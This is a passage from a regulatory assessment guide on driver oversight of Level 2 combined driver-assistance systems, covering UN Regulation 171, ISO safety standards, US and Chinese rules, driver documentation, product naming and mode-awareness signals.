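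A draft supplement may also change the original text. It would clarify the rule that the system is off at the start of each trip, and delete the reference to system-initiated manoeuvres from the list of things the driver must be told. An assessor should therefore record the supplement as well as the series.

### Norway's reservation

When the working party reviewed the 02 series in January 2026, Norway's delegate welcomed the improved driver monitoring but said that the extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring DCAS too close to automated driving systems.

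Under the original text, the driver holds the wheel and commands or confirms each lane change. In a car that uses everything the 02 series allows, the driver may do neither for long stretches of motorway and only have to watch, but the legal duty is no lighter. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international federation of motoring organisations, warns that people can mistake advanced hands-free technologies for self-driving systems, even though the driver remains responsible.

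There is a case for the change, because a driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, and a camera that tracks the driver's gaze gives better evidence of supervision. However, a driver can also look ahead while thinking about something else, and UNECE acknowledges in the original text that monitoring cannot directly assess this "cognitive disengagement".

The working party had little evidence to settle the matter. China's delegate asked whether anything showed that the earlier series were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series adds uses and does not correct safety deficiencies in the one before. The working party's chair said that he expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data. The 01 series had then been in force for less than four months, so there can have been little experience of it to report.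 An approval under the 02 series will show that a car meets the rules for hands-off manoeuvres, but not whether ordinary drivers can supervise them. Norway's objection is a good reason to test that.

### ISO 26262 and controllability

ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, is the car industry's standard for functional safety. It deals with hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers take a malfunction, such as lane centring that suddenly pulls to the left, and place it in a driving situation, such as a country road with oncoming traffic. They then rate the combination on three scales:

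- severity, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones
- exposure, meaning how likely the car is to be in that situation, from E0 to E4
- controllability, meaning the chance that the driver or someone else can still avoid the harm, from C0 for generally controllable to C3 for difficult or impossible to control.

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. If none of the ratings is zero, the sum of their three digits gives the level. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. For lower sums, the standard requires only ordinary quality management.

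Suppose that the sudden pull to the left could kill (S3), that the situation is common (E4) and that few drivers could correct it in time (C3). Together, these ratings give level D. If the manufacturer limits the steering force so that almost anyone can hold the car straight, controllability improves to C1 and the level falls to B. The standard's guidance associates C1 with at least 99% of drivers avoiding harm, C2 with at least 90% and C3 with fewer than 90%.

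Driver override is thus both a feature of the car and part of the risk calculation. An optimistic view of what drivers can do lowers the required safety level and therefore the rigour of the engineering. An assessor who finds a surprisingly low level should ask for the evidence behind the controllability rating.

The rating assumes a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and takes due care. That is reasonable for a fault in ordinary driving, when the driver is already controlling the car. It is more doubtful for sustained assistance, because drivers' attention can lapse. If 99% of alert drivers would correct a steering fault, many more than 1% of inattentive drivers may fail to do so.

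Regulation 171 also relies on controllability, but its general provisions set no percentage. It requires a design that accounts for the driver's potential reaction time, so that the driver can intervene safely at any time, even during a manoeuvre. UNECE lists driver monitoring, changes to the car's position in the lane and limits on steering output among the possible ways to achieve this. A manufacturer can use its ISO 26262 analysis to support its case, but the authority must still judge whether the result satisfies the regulation.

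### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality. It applies when every part works as designed but the car still does something dangerous. For example, a neural network may fail to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The network's weakness is a "functional insufficiency", and the combination of trailer and sky is the "triggering condition" that exposes it.

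Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the function works, and search for unknown ones through simulation, track tests and road driving. Because they can never show that this search is complete, the standard requires the manufacturer to define an acceptable level of remaining risk and argue that the system achieves it. The standard does not prescribe that level, so two manufacturers can follow it and accept different risks.

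ISO 21448 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. Some misuse creates a hazard directly, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in a town. Other misuse doesn't change how the car behaves but makes the driver less likely to intervene in time, as when the driver stops watching the road. This is the most useful part of the standard for driver oversight because it requires engineers to treat inattention as a normal part of the system's use, and a manual that forbids it is only one possible measure.

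The standard excludes deliberate alteration of how the system operates, which it treats as abuse, but Regulation 171 requires effective measures against both foreseeable misuse and unauthorised modification of the software and hardware. The boundary between the two is not always obvious. For example, a weight on the steering wheel that imitates the driver's hands alters nothing inside the car, but its purpose is to defeat a safeguard. Such devices are well known, so a manufacturer would struggle to call them unforeseeable.

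### ISO/PAS 8800 and learned components

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both standards for components that use AI. It guides engineers in setting safety requirements for a component, choosing and checking its data, testing it, arguing that it is safe enough and monitoring it after release. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than a full standard. ISO must later revise it, convert it into a full standard or withdraw it, so an assessor should expect its content to change.

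The specification mainly helps in assessing the tasks assigned to the AI rather than those left to the driver. For a network that detects poor visibility, an assessor can ask whether the training data included low sun, wet roads and dirty lenses, how often the network missed each, and how the manufacturer would learn of new failures. The same questions apply to a network that monitors the driver's gaze, where the relevant conditions include sunglasses, different face shapes and darkness.

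This analysis accounts for the driver mainly through assumptions. For example, engineers might accept that a network misses obstacles at a certain rate because they assume the driver will usually brake. The network's test results cannot confirm that assumption, so if the manufacturer has no evidence from drivers, the accepted error rate is based on a guess.

### The United States

The United States is not a party to the 1958 Agreement, and manufacturers there certify their own cars. Federal safety standards cover areas such as brakes and the marking of controls, but none specifies how a driver must be able to supervise a Level 2 system. A manufacturer can therefore sell such a system without showing an authority how its status display or override works.

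NHTSA can act on a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety even when the vehicle breaches no specific standard. Poor support for oversight can count as such a defect. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because the controls on its Autosteer function might not be enough to prevent misuse, and it added checks and alerts through a software update. By then NHTSA had been investigating crashes for more than two years, while the cars remained on sale and on the road.

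In 2021, NHTSA also ordered manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use. The American regime is therefore more useful to an assessor for evidence than for criteria. Its investigation files and recall reports show how oversight has failed in practice. An assessor who needs a pass criterion for an American car can use one from Regulation 171, while stating that it has no legal force in the United States.

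### China

China, which is also not a party to the 1958 Agreement, now has a mandatory national standard for what it calls combined driver assistance systems. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced the standard on 2 July 2026 (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its number is GB 47955-2026, according to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

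China's mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems covers simple systems that stay in one lane, basic systems that work across several lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. *China erlässt verpflichtenden Standard für kombinierte Fahrerassistenzsysteme* (2026), a Chinese state media report in German, reports that it also sets basic requirements for functions, data recording, the manufacturer's safety assurance, interaction between driver and vehicle, user instructions and user training. According to the ministry, the standard will support market access, quality supervision and the tracing of events after an incident. In 2026, 70% of new passenger cars in China have combined assistance, and more than 30% have the navigation-assisted kind.

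The Chinese rule's inclusion of user training is notable because Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to provide information materials but places no requirements on drivers. UNECE notes in the regulation's introduction, however, that work on it had shown that drivers need sufficient knowledge. The Chinese rule's effect will depend on what manufacturers have to do. A lesson that drivers must complete before first use would add substantially to the manual, while a video they can skip would add little.

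China, much like the UN, covers driver assistance and automated driving in separate documents. Its mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode. An assessor should check which standard a manufacturer has used, because only the one for combined assistance covers systems that the driver must supervise at all times.

### Sources for each requirement

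The table lists the main sources for a DCAS. Paragraph numbers refer to the original 2024 text of Regulation 171, so an assessor working with the 01 or 02 series of amendments has to check them against that series. Protective functions are covered by their own UN regulations instead of Regulation 171, and in the EU the General Safety Regulation also governs how drivers may switch some of them off. The entries in the last column are benchmarks and are not binding for cars.

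| Requirement | UN Regulation 171 | ISO standards | General AI frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation the driver can use | 5.6, driver information materials | ISO 21448: known limits and foreseeable misuse that the driver needs to hear about | AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) and (b); Fraunhofer catalogue, user manual |
| Mode awareness | 5.1.2, strategies for mode awareness; 5.5.2.4, mode confusion; 5.5.4.1, status and messages | ISO 21448: misuse that follows from misunderstanding the system; ISO/PAS 8800: errors in learned components that feed the status display | AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) and (c) |
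| Driver override | 5.1.4, override at any time; 5.5.3.4, priority for the driver's input | ISO 26262: controllability of a malfunction | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d) and (e) |
| Deactivation | 5.1.4, deactivation at any time; 5.5.3.3, switching off the system or a feature | ISO 26262: controllability when assistance ends unexpectedly | AI Act, Article 14(4)(e); ALTAI, "stop button"; Fraunhofer catalogue, shutdown of the whole application and each subfunction |

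## What the driver must be told before using the system

Adequate driver documentation gives an ordinary driver enough accurate information to decide when to use a system, supervise it and take back control, in a form the driver can find and understand. It includes the manual, videos, web pages and on-screen messages, as well as the product's name and advertising, which shape a driver's expectations before they open the manual.

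### The driver's material and the authority's file

A manufacturer seeking approval under UN Regulation 171 describes the system to both the driver and the approval authority. UNECE requires a technical file for the authority that lists what the system senses and controls, shows how its units connect and explains how the manufacturer keeps it safe when something fails. The manufacturer can keep its confidential hazard analysis on its own premises if the authority can inspect it there. The manufacturer must keep these records available for at least ten years after production of the vehicle ends.

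Drivers have little use for a circuit diagram, and a thorough technical file does not show that the manual is good. However, the file must include a model of the information for users, the relevant extract from the owner's manual, and a description of how the manufacturer encourages drivers to understand the system's limits. An assessor with access to the file can therefore check whether drivers have been told about the same weaknesses as the authority.

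The manufacturer's declaration of system capability is a good starting point for deciding what to tell the driver. It states, for example, the highest speed at which the car can avoid a stationary vehicle without the driver's help, and whether the system responds to toll stations, roadworks and traffic lights. The rules on driver information do not expressly require the manufacturer to publish these details. A system counts as having a declared capability if it succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. The authority could therefore accept the statement "The car brakes for stationary vehicles" even if the car fails up to one test in ten, although most drivers would read it as a promise.

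### What paragraph 5.6 requires

Paragraph 5.6 of the original 2024 text requires the manufacturer to provide information beyond the user manual and lists ten items that this information must cover. The second column of the table rephrases each item as questions an assessor could ask a driver.

| Item in paragraph 5.6 | What the driver should be able to answer |
| --- | --- |
| (a) Responsibilities and appropriate use | What do I still have to do while the car steers? |
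| (b) How, and how far, the system assists | Which parts of driving does each feature help with? |
| (c) Capabilities and limitations | What does the system respond to, and what can it miss? |
| (d) System boundaries | On which roads, at what speeds and in what weather does it work? |
| (e) Modes and transitions | What makes it start, pause or stop assisting? |
| (f) Transitions to other systems | When one function ends, does another take over? |
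| (g) Driver disengagement detection | How does the car check on me, and what happens if I ignore its warnings? |
| (h) Privacy management | What data does the system use about me, and what can I control? |
| (i) Override | Which inputs take priority, and does assistance resume afterwards? |
| (j) Controls, displays and messages | How do I switch it on and off, what do its signals mean, and what will the car do at a boundary or after a failure? |

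Limitations and boundaries are easy to confuse. On a dry motorway at 100 km/h, a system may be well within its boundaries and still fail to detect a tyre lying in the lane. If the manual explains only the boundaries, the driver may conclude that the system doesn't need to be watched within them.

The manual's entry on failures should describe the neural network's errors as well as the warning lights for broken sensors. These errors trigger no warning light, so the driver has to know about them in advance.

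UNECE requires terminology that a non-technical audience can understand, but it sets no reading level and does not require manufacturers to test the text on readers. "Lateral assistance transitions to stand-by when preconditions are no longer met" is accurate, but most people would not understand it. "The car stops steering if it loses sight of the lane markings, and you must steer at once" describes one such case in plain words and includes what the driver must do.

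The information must also be free, easily accessible and specific to the vehicle type. Free access matters most to people who borrow, rent or buy a used car, because nobody at a dealership has shown them how the system works. An assessor can quickly test access by looking for the material without an owner's account. A general page about the brand's driver assistance would not be enough if the systems differ between models.

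The end of paragraph 5.6 bars the manufacturer from describing the system in a way that would mislead customers about its capabilities, limits or level of automation. This ban covers the manufacturer's documentation, including educational material for consumers. For marketing, the introduction to the UNECE regulation says only that promotion "should" avoid terms that national authorities have found misleading.

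Annex 3 also requires the manufacturer to outline a strategy for getting drivers to look at the material, something manuals usually lack. UNECE's example is a regular notification that invites the driver to review the material when they switch the system on at the start of a drive. The manufacturer does not have to show that any drivers do so.

If a car approved under a later series offers hands-off driving or system-initiated manoeuvres, the explanation of how the system assists should cover these features too.

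### A boundary the system cannot detect

Suppose a manufacturer designs lane centring for roads with normal grip and declares ice outside the system boundaries. The car cannot recognise black ice until a tyre slips. The manufacturer must justify such a boundary to the authority and describe how the system behaves if it stays active beyond it.

Instructions on when not to use the system should refer to conditions the driver can observe. "Do not use on icy roads" is a poor instruction because the driver, like the system, often cannot detect black ice. An adequate instruction might tell the driver to switch the function off when the outside temperature is near freezing and the road could be wet, and explain that the car may go on steering normally until it loses grip.

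The information given to the driver also has to say that the car will give no warning when it exceeds a boundary it does not detect. A driver whose car has chimed and handed back the steering at the end of every motorway may reasonably assume that silence means the conditions are fine. Paragraph 5.6 lists the car's behaviour when reaching a boundary separately from its behaviour when exceeding one, and this statement belongs under the second entry.

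An assessor can compare the manufacturer's list of boundaries the system cannot detect with the material given to the driver. For each boundary, the material should name a cue that the driver can perceive. Where no such cue exists, the manufacturer cannot plausibly rely on the driver and must base its justification on the design, such as a lower maximum speed in cold weather.

### An update that changes the car's behaviour

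A driver has learned over a year that the car slows to about 90 km/h for the sharp bends on the way to work. After an update installs a retrained network, the car takes the same bends at 105 km/h. This may still be within every legal limit, but the driver waits for the car to slow as it used to, and is probably less careful than someone new to the car would be.

Regulation 171 deals with system changes mainly through the type-approval authority, which the manufacturer must notify of modifications to the vehicle type. The manufacturer must also comply with UN Regulation 156 on software updates. For over-the-air updates, Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to tell the user beforehand what will change in the vehicle's functions, and afterwards about any related changes to the manual.

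Paragraph 5.6 requires information on the vehicle type but does not mention software updates. Two cars of the same type can run different software for weeks, so a single web page may not be accurate for both. The manufacturer can easily solve this by showing the software version on each page and keeping the old pages online.

An update notice should tell the driver how the car's behaviour may change and how to respond. For example, "the car may now enter bends faster than before, so be ready to brake" is more useful than "improved performance in curves", which gives the driver nothing to act on. The notice should also be shown to each driver, because the person who approves the update may not be the next one to drive. Under the original text, the system is off at the start of each trip and the driver must deliberately switch it on, which is a convenient moment to show a short message.

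Retraining a network can cause changes that nobody intended, and the manufacturer can describe only those it has found. An assessor should therefore ask for a comparison of the old and new versions in situations where drivers have come to rely on the car. If the comparison shows scattered differences that a short message could not convey, the manufacturer should fix the software before releasing it.

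### What drivers know about their systems

The Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) is the broadest recent summary of the evidence. It reviews 59 studies of Level 2 systems, 27 of which looked at what drivers understand about the systems' capabilities. The UK government commissioned the review from the National Centre for Social Research.

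The evidence on whether people read manuals is indirect but discouraging. Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed owners and non-owners of Teslas in China, using questions drawn entirely from owner's manuals, and the owners did no better than the non-owners. The researchers suggested that the manuals' length puts readers off and that dealerships may give too little guidance. DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) likewise found poor knowledge among owners and non-owners in North America. These surveys cannot distinguish people who never opened the manual from people who read it and forgot.

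In Zhang and colleagues' survey, only 9% of more than 700 participants knew that Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night. About 20% wrongly thought they could take their hands off the wheel while it was active, although the car displays a message telling them to keep hold of it. Participants better understood their general duty to monitor the system, scoring an average of 3.87 out of 5. It seems easier to teach drivers that they must supervise the system than what to look out for.

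Other drivers held beliefs that a manual should have corrected. Some thought adaptive cruise control responds to traffic lights. In a study of 50 people in everyday driving, some expected the car to handle vehicles cutting in, blurred lane markings and sharp curves, none of which the system was built to manage. Kim and colleagues (2021) found that misuse, including using the system in rain, fog or on residential streets, accounted for nearly 60% of the safety-critical events they examined.

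Drivers are also poor judges of their own knowledge. In two of the studies that the Department for Transport reviewed, participants rated their understanding highly but did badly on objective questions, especially about limitations. A Chinese study found self-ratings and scores broadly consistent, though its researchers were wary of comparing them directly. An assessor should not accept a customer survey in which owners report that the manual was clear as evidence that drivers understand the system.

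These results are somewhat uncertain because the surveys used volunteers or other convenience samples, many of the experiments were small and brief, and only one of the 59 studies took place in the UK. The Department for Transport also warns policymakers against relying too heavily on research about existing Level 2 systems when considering newer DCAS with system-initiated manoeuvres. There is little reason to expect the newer systems to be easier to understand, since they do more and leave the driver with the same responsibility.

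### Whether training and tutorials help

Training can help, at least in the short term. In a simulator study by Itoh and colleagues (2018), drivers who learned about the system's displays and controls beforehand took over faster. Lee and colleagues (2020) found that detailed information about possible failures reduced the loss of trust after a system reached its limits, but not after a malfunction. In their later study, however, drivers with different levels of instruction reported similar trust after a practice drive of five to ten minutes.

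Good training should lower a driver's trust if the driver overestimates the car. Walker and colleagues (2018) found that after people drove a Level 2 car on real roads, they trusted it less to handle rain, darkness or a deer crossing the road, even though they had not met all of those situations on the drive. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that trust rose with length of use and might have exceeded what the system could do, which fits the "learned carelessness" that Sterz and colleagues describe.

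*User Education in Automated Driving* (Forster, Hergeth and colleagues, 2019) compared a manual with an interactive tutorial. Each of 24 participants studied the manual, the tutorial or only a generic description before using an automated driving system in a simulator. Both the manual and the tutorial improved understanding and performance. The groups were too small to show which works better, and participants had to complete their lesson, whereas car owners generally don't have to. The result suggests that a manual can teach people who read it, so owners' poor knowledge may partly reflect how the information is delivered.

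An in-car tutorial could address that problem by appearing when the driver first switches the function on. The Department for Transport recommends exploring in-car tutorials along with driving schools and online courses, but there is little evidence that they work in daily use. DeGuzman and Donmez argue that drivers cannot realistically learn and recall every limitation, and that training should stress that the system makes mistakes the driver has to catch. That seems right as the core of a lesson, but the lesson also needs a few specific examples of those limits, such as pedestrians at night, because drivers cannot learn where to look from a general warning.

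### Product names as documentation

Even drivers who never open the manual see the product's name. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (2019), which American insurers fund, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on Level 2 systems, telling them only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names, which included "Super Cruise" and "Driving Assistant Plus". Some respondents must have known Autopilot from the news, so the difference reflects the system's reputation as well as its name.

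The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), an American research charity, described the same system to 90 participants under one of two invented names. Some were told about "AutonoDrive" in a briefing that stressed its capabilities, and the others about "DriveAssist" in a briefing that stressed its limits and the driver's duties. The first group expected more of the system. Presentation can therefore change what people expect, but because the name and the briefing changed together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

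### The California case against Tesla

Tesla's defence in California relied on the idea that accurate documentation can correct a misleading name. From May 2021, its website advertised "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described a system designed to make whole trips without any action by the person in the driver's seat. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses manufacturers and dealers, filed an administrative complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

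Tesla's lawyers answered that the company had told customers in numerous disclosures to supervise the features actively. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024), they also argued that "capability" referred to what the cars would do after future updates. WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe* lists further defences: the term "self-driving" was aspirational, the state had tolerated the names for years, and an order to drop them would infringe free speech. In its complaint, quoted by The Drive, the DMV argued that the disclaimers contradicted the advertising and did not cure the violation.

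After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge agreed with the California DMV that both of Tesla's product names were misleading, and proposed suspending the company's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), dated 16 December, reports that the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

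Tesla then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and so avoided the suspension, as the DMV confirmed on 17 February 2026 in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*. Carscoops' *Tesla complied with California regulators then sued them anyway* (2026) reports that Tesla discontinued the feature itself in the United States and Canada. Four days before the DMV's announcement, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the agency "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser. heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla filed the suit in the Superior Court of California.

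Tesla's customers have had less success. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California buyers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court found no proof that all of them had read the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website, as Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* explains. That reason doesn't settle whether the statement was true.

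The DMV is a state agency in a country outside the 1958 Agreement, so its finding does not settle what a European authority should conclude under Regulation 171. The judge also held that the DMV did not need evidence that the advertising had deceived anyone, so the decision adds nothing to the research on what drivers believe. The decision is useful to an assessor for its reasoning on disclaimers. It held that a correct manual did not make the names acceptable, and the same reasoning fits the ban in paragraph 5.6.

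An assessor can test a system's name by showing it to people who don't know the product and asking them what the driver would have to do. "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" should be tested this way as much as the name it replaced, because the word that corrects the claim, "Supervised", comes after it in brackets.

### Whether documentation only shifts the blame

Critics can object that all this material protects the manufacturer more than the driver. If a car hits a pedestrian at night, the manufacturer can point to its written warning about that risk, and the driver takes the blame for not reading it.

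UNECE concedes much of the factual basis for this objection in the introduction to Regulation 171, which states that neither the regulation nor the approval authority can guarantee that drivers appropriately review and understand the material. Complete documentation therefore shows that the manufacturer supplied the information, but not that the driver read or understood it. When only 9% of people know about a limit, a warning about it does very little to protect pedestrians.

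Manufacturers still have good reasons not to cut back on written information. A careful driver needs somewhere to find out how to override the system. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers who understood the system better trusted and relied on it less, although a survey cannot establish which caused which. Investigators and buyers can also hold the manufacturer to a published limit.

The objection justifies a stricter test. For every warning in the manual, the assessor can ask what happens if the driver has never read it. If the car slows down, alerts the driver or prevents the system from activating, the warning is a useful addition to a safeguard. If avoiding a collision with a pedestrian depends only on the driver remembering the warning, the manufacturer should have to either produce evidence that drivers know it or change the car.

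## Knowing whether the function is active

A driver who knows the manual thoroughly can still be wrong about what the car is doing at a given moment. Mode awareness means knowing whether a function is off, on standby or active, and what it is doing. Mode confusion means being wrong about which mode the system is in.

The more dangerous mistake is to think the car is steering when it is not, because then nobody is steering. Thinking a function is off when it is on can also cause a crash. Suppose a driver follows a lorry at 70 km/h with adaptive cruise control set to 120 km/h, and forgets that the function is on. The driver takes an exit, the lorry stays on the motorway, and the car accelerates towards the bend.

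*Driving Towards Inclusion* (2024), a review of accessibility in autonomous vehicles, notes that drivers who are confused about the mode are also confused about their own role. It describes this as a serious concern for older people and people with low cognitive abilities, who are more likely to have a poor understanding of what the system is doing.

### Lessons from aircraft

The idea comes largely from research on aircraft automation. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but had the autopilot in a mode that treated their entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the intended rate. The display showed almost the same digits in both modes.

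In 1995 the human factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods described mode awareness as the ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. They argued that this becomes harder as systems gain more modes and switch between them without a command. Driver assistance has developed in the same way, but pilots, unlike most drivers, train on each type of vehicle they operate and usually have a colleague checking the same display.

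Researchers have since applied this kind of analysis to cars. *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* describes simulator experiments in which Lee and colleagues used a formal method to redesign a cruise control display. Such methods compare the machine's actual modes with the driver's simpler mental model to find events that change the mode without changing the driver's model. Lee and colleagues found that a clear display mattered as much as a correct and compact mental model. They removed the confusing transitions by separating the modes, but this made the display complicated.

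### The mode model in UN Regulation 171

In the original 2024 text of Regulation 171, UNECE defines the modes in paragraphs 2.17 to 2.18.2.2. They fit inside one another:

- **Off:** the system cannot assist.
- **On:** the driver has requested assistance. The system is then either active or in stand-by.
  - **Active:** the system considers itself within its boundaries and is assisting.
  - **Stand-by:** the system is on but is not controlling anything. Stand-by has two forms.
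    - **Passive:** the system considers itself within its boundaries, and nothing prevents it from becoming active.
    - **Inactive:** the system considers itself outside its boundaries, or some other condition prevents it from becoming active.

UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025), the Spanish edition of the 01 series, keeps these definitions but numbers them 2.14 to 2.15.2.2. The table describes the transitions in the original text.

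| Transition | What causes it |
| --- | --- |
| To off, at the start of a trip | Starting the car, whatever mode the driver used last |
| Off to on | A deliberate action by the driver, and nothing else |
| Stand-by to active | The driver is in the seat with the belt fastened, the system can monitor the driver, it has detected no relevant failure or exceeded boundary, and the other required safety systems work |
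| Active to stand-by | The system identifies that it has exceeded a boundary |
| Active to stand-by or off | Another condition for staying active no longer holds |
| Inactive to passive, or back | The conditions for becoming active return or disappear |
| Any "on" mode to off | The driver switches the system off, or a failure affects the whole system |

A function is "on" when the driver has asked for it and "active" when the car is carrying it out. If a driver presses the button for a motorway function on a town street, the function may go into stand-by, where it is on but inactive. The press worked and a symbol lit up, so the driver has reason to believe that the car is steering when it isn't.

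The driver information rules require the car to show stand-by, where applicable, and active mode. Stand-by can be passive, meaning that assistance is available, or inactive, meaning that it is not. The rules do not require separate indications for the two, so a manufacturer can use one grey symbol for both. An assessor should check whether the display distinguishes them, especially if pressing the button again does nothing in one of the two.

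The regulation also does not generally require the driver to take a new action before assistance resumes, although it lists conditions for the function to become active. One car may start steering again as soon as it detects lane markings, while another may require a button press. Drivers who change cars can easily expect the wrong behavior.

Each feature can also have its own mode, so when the system is on, one feature may be active, another in stand-by and a third off. A similar complication arose under UN Regulation 79, the older steering rules. In a supplement in force since January 2024, UNECE addressed cars in which a single control activates both lane keeping and assisted lane changes. On a suitable road, that control puts both functions into stand-by, but on other roads it activates only lane keeping. The driver may not have thought about this difference.

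### What the car must tell the driver

Paragraph 5.5.4.1.1 of the original text lists seven things the system must inform the driver about. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the regulation.

| Item | What the driver must hear, see or feel | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (a) | Whether the system or feature is in stand-by or active | A green wheel symbol while the car steers |
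| (b) | An ongoing manoeuvre | "Changing to left lane" |
| (c) | A need for a specific action | "Check mirror" |
| (d) | A boundary that the system has reached while active, unless (a) already shows it | "Bend too sharp: steer" |
| (e) | An upcoming boundary that the system has detected | "Motorway ends in 500 m" |
| (f) | A failure, unless the system is off | "Camera blocked: no steering assistance" |
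| (g) | A manoeuvre that the system proposes or intends to start | "Overtake? Confirm with indicator" |

"Off" is not on the list, so a missing symbol may be the only sign that the system is off. If a driver tries to switch on a feature that has failed, the system must notify the driver of the failure. It must also inform the driver of an approaching boundary with "appropriate lead time", but the manufacturer must justify how many seconds that means.

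The signals must be unambiguous and timely, and must not cause confusion. UNECE also wants their design to encourage drivers to understand the system's state, its capabilities and their own tasks. A symbol that lights up when the car steers meets only part of that aim, because it does not show that the driver still has to watch for stationary vehicles.

The 01 series also requires the system to display a request to stay engaged in driving when it is first activated after the car starts. Information about a manoeuvre must now include its start, its cancellation and whether it will resume after traffic forces the car to stop. Indicator lights alone no longer count as telling the driver about a proposed manoeuvre, which is sensible because a driver may not notice a lamp that the system switched on. If the system can initiate manoeuvres, UNECE requires it to show whether, in the current mode,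 it might start one by itself or only after the driver commands or confirms it.

Those additions reflect a growing number of modes. With hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres, "active" can mean at least three different ways of dividing the work between driver and system under the 01 series, and four under the 02 series, which combines the two. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) calls such technology, nicknamed "Level 2++", risky. One reason to share that concern is that a single green light can no longer show drivers what they have to do.

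### When steering stops but speed control continues

A car's lane centring can reach its limit in a tight bend on a country road and go into stand-by while the speed control stays active. The system has then dropped from Level 2 to Level 1. The driver's feet are still off the pedals and the car still slows when the one ahead slows, so most of what the driver can feel suggests that the assistance is working.

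A single symbol for the whole system would be misleading here, whatever its colour. The status rule covers "the system or feature", which supports separate symbols for steering and speed. If the steering stopped because of a failure, the original text more explicitly requires the car to show, in an easily understood way, which features remain or which are missing.

A manufacturer could end steering assistance and speed control together. That would be easier to understand, but if it happened in a bend, the car would start to slow just as the driver had to take over the steering, and traffic behind might not expect it. Keeping speed control on and making the loss of steering assistance obvious seems better, provided drivers notice the change. An assessor can check this by asking drivers, shortly after the change, what the car is controlling.

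When the driver switches the system off, the regulation also prohibits the car from automatically changing to another system that provides continuous steering or speed control. Otherwise, ordinary cruise control could take over without the driver realizing it.

### When lane markings fade

A car is travelling at 100 km/h on a road where the markings have worn away. Its camera can no longer detect them, so the steering assistance goes into stand-by and a small symbol changes from green to grey, without any sound. If the car is 1.9 metres wide, in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane and pointing one degree off course, its tyres reach the edge of the lane in about 1.7 seconds. A driver looking at a passenger could miss both the symbol change and the drift.

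A change with no notification would breach the original text, which requires a system to notify the driver immediately when it identifies that a boundary has been exceeded. The grey symbol is harder to judge because the general rules let the manufacturer choose visual, audible or haptic (touch-based) signals, alone or in a combination appropriate to the circumstances. The manufacturer could argue that a symbol is enough. An assessor could answer that a change nobody notices is not a timely signal, and would have a stronger case with data from drivers.

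Paragraph 5.3.7.1.4 requires a visual warning together with a sound or vibration, but only later, when the system has reached its boundary conditions, the driver is not steering and a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking unintentionally. The system must then also avoid a sudden loss of steering support. This protection may fail where lane markings are worn, because the system has to locate a marking to detect a tyre crossing it. A lane departure warning that uses the same camera is likely to have the same problem.

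UNECE requires the system to end its steering assistance in a controllable way. A gradual release is easier to control than an abrupt one but also easier to miss, so the driver depends more on a separate signal that the assistance has ended.

A proposed supplement to the 01 series would reword the boundary rule. The draft, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, requires the system to "leave active mode" except when responding to an unavailable driver. This wording appears to let the system switch off completely instead of waiting in stand-by. That would make it less likely to resume steering unannounced, but the driver would need to know that it would not reactivate by itself.

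All of this depends on the car detecting that it has lost the markings. If the network misclassifies a line of tar as a lane marking, the system still registers conditions as within its operating limits and the symbol stays green.

### A car that offers both Level 2 and Level 3

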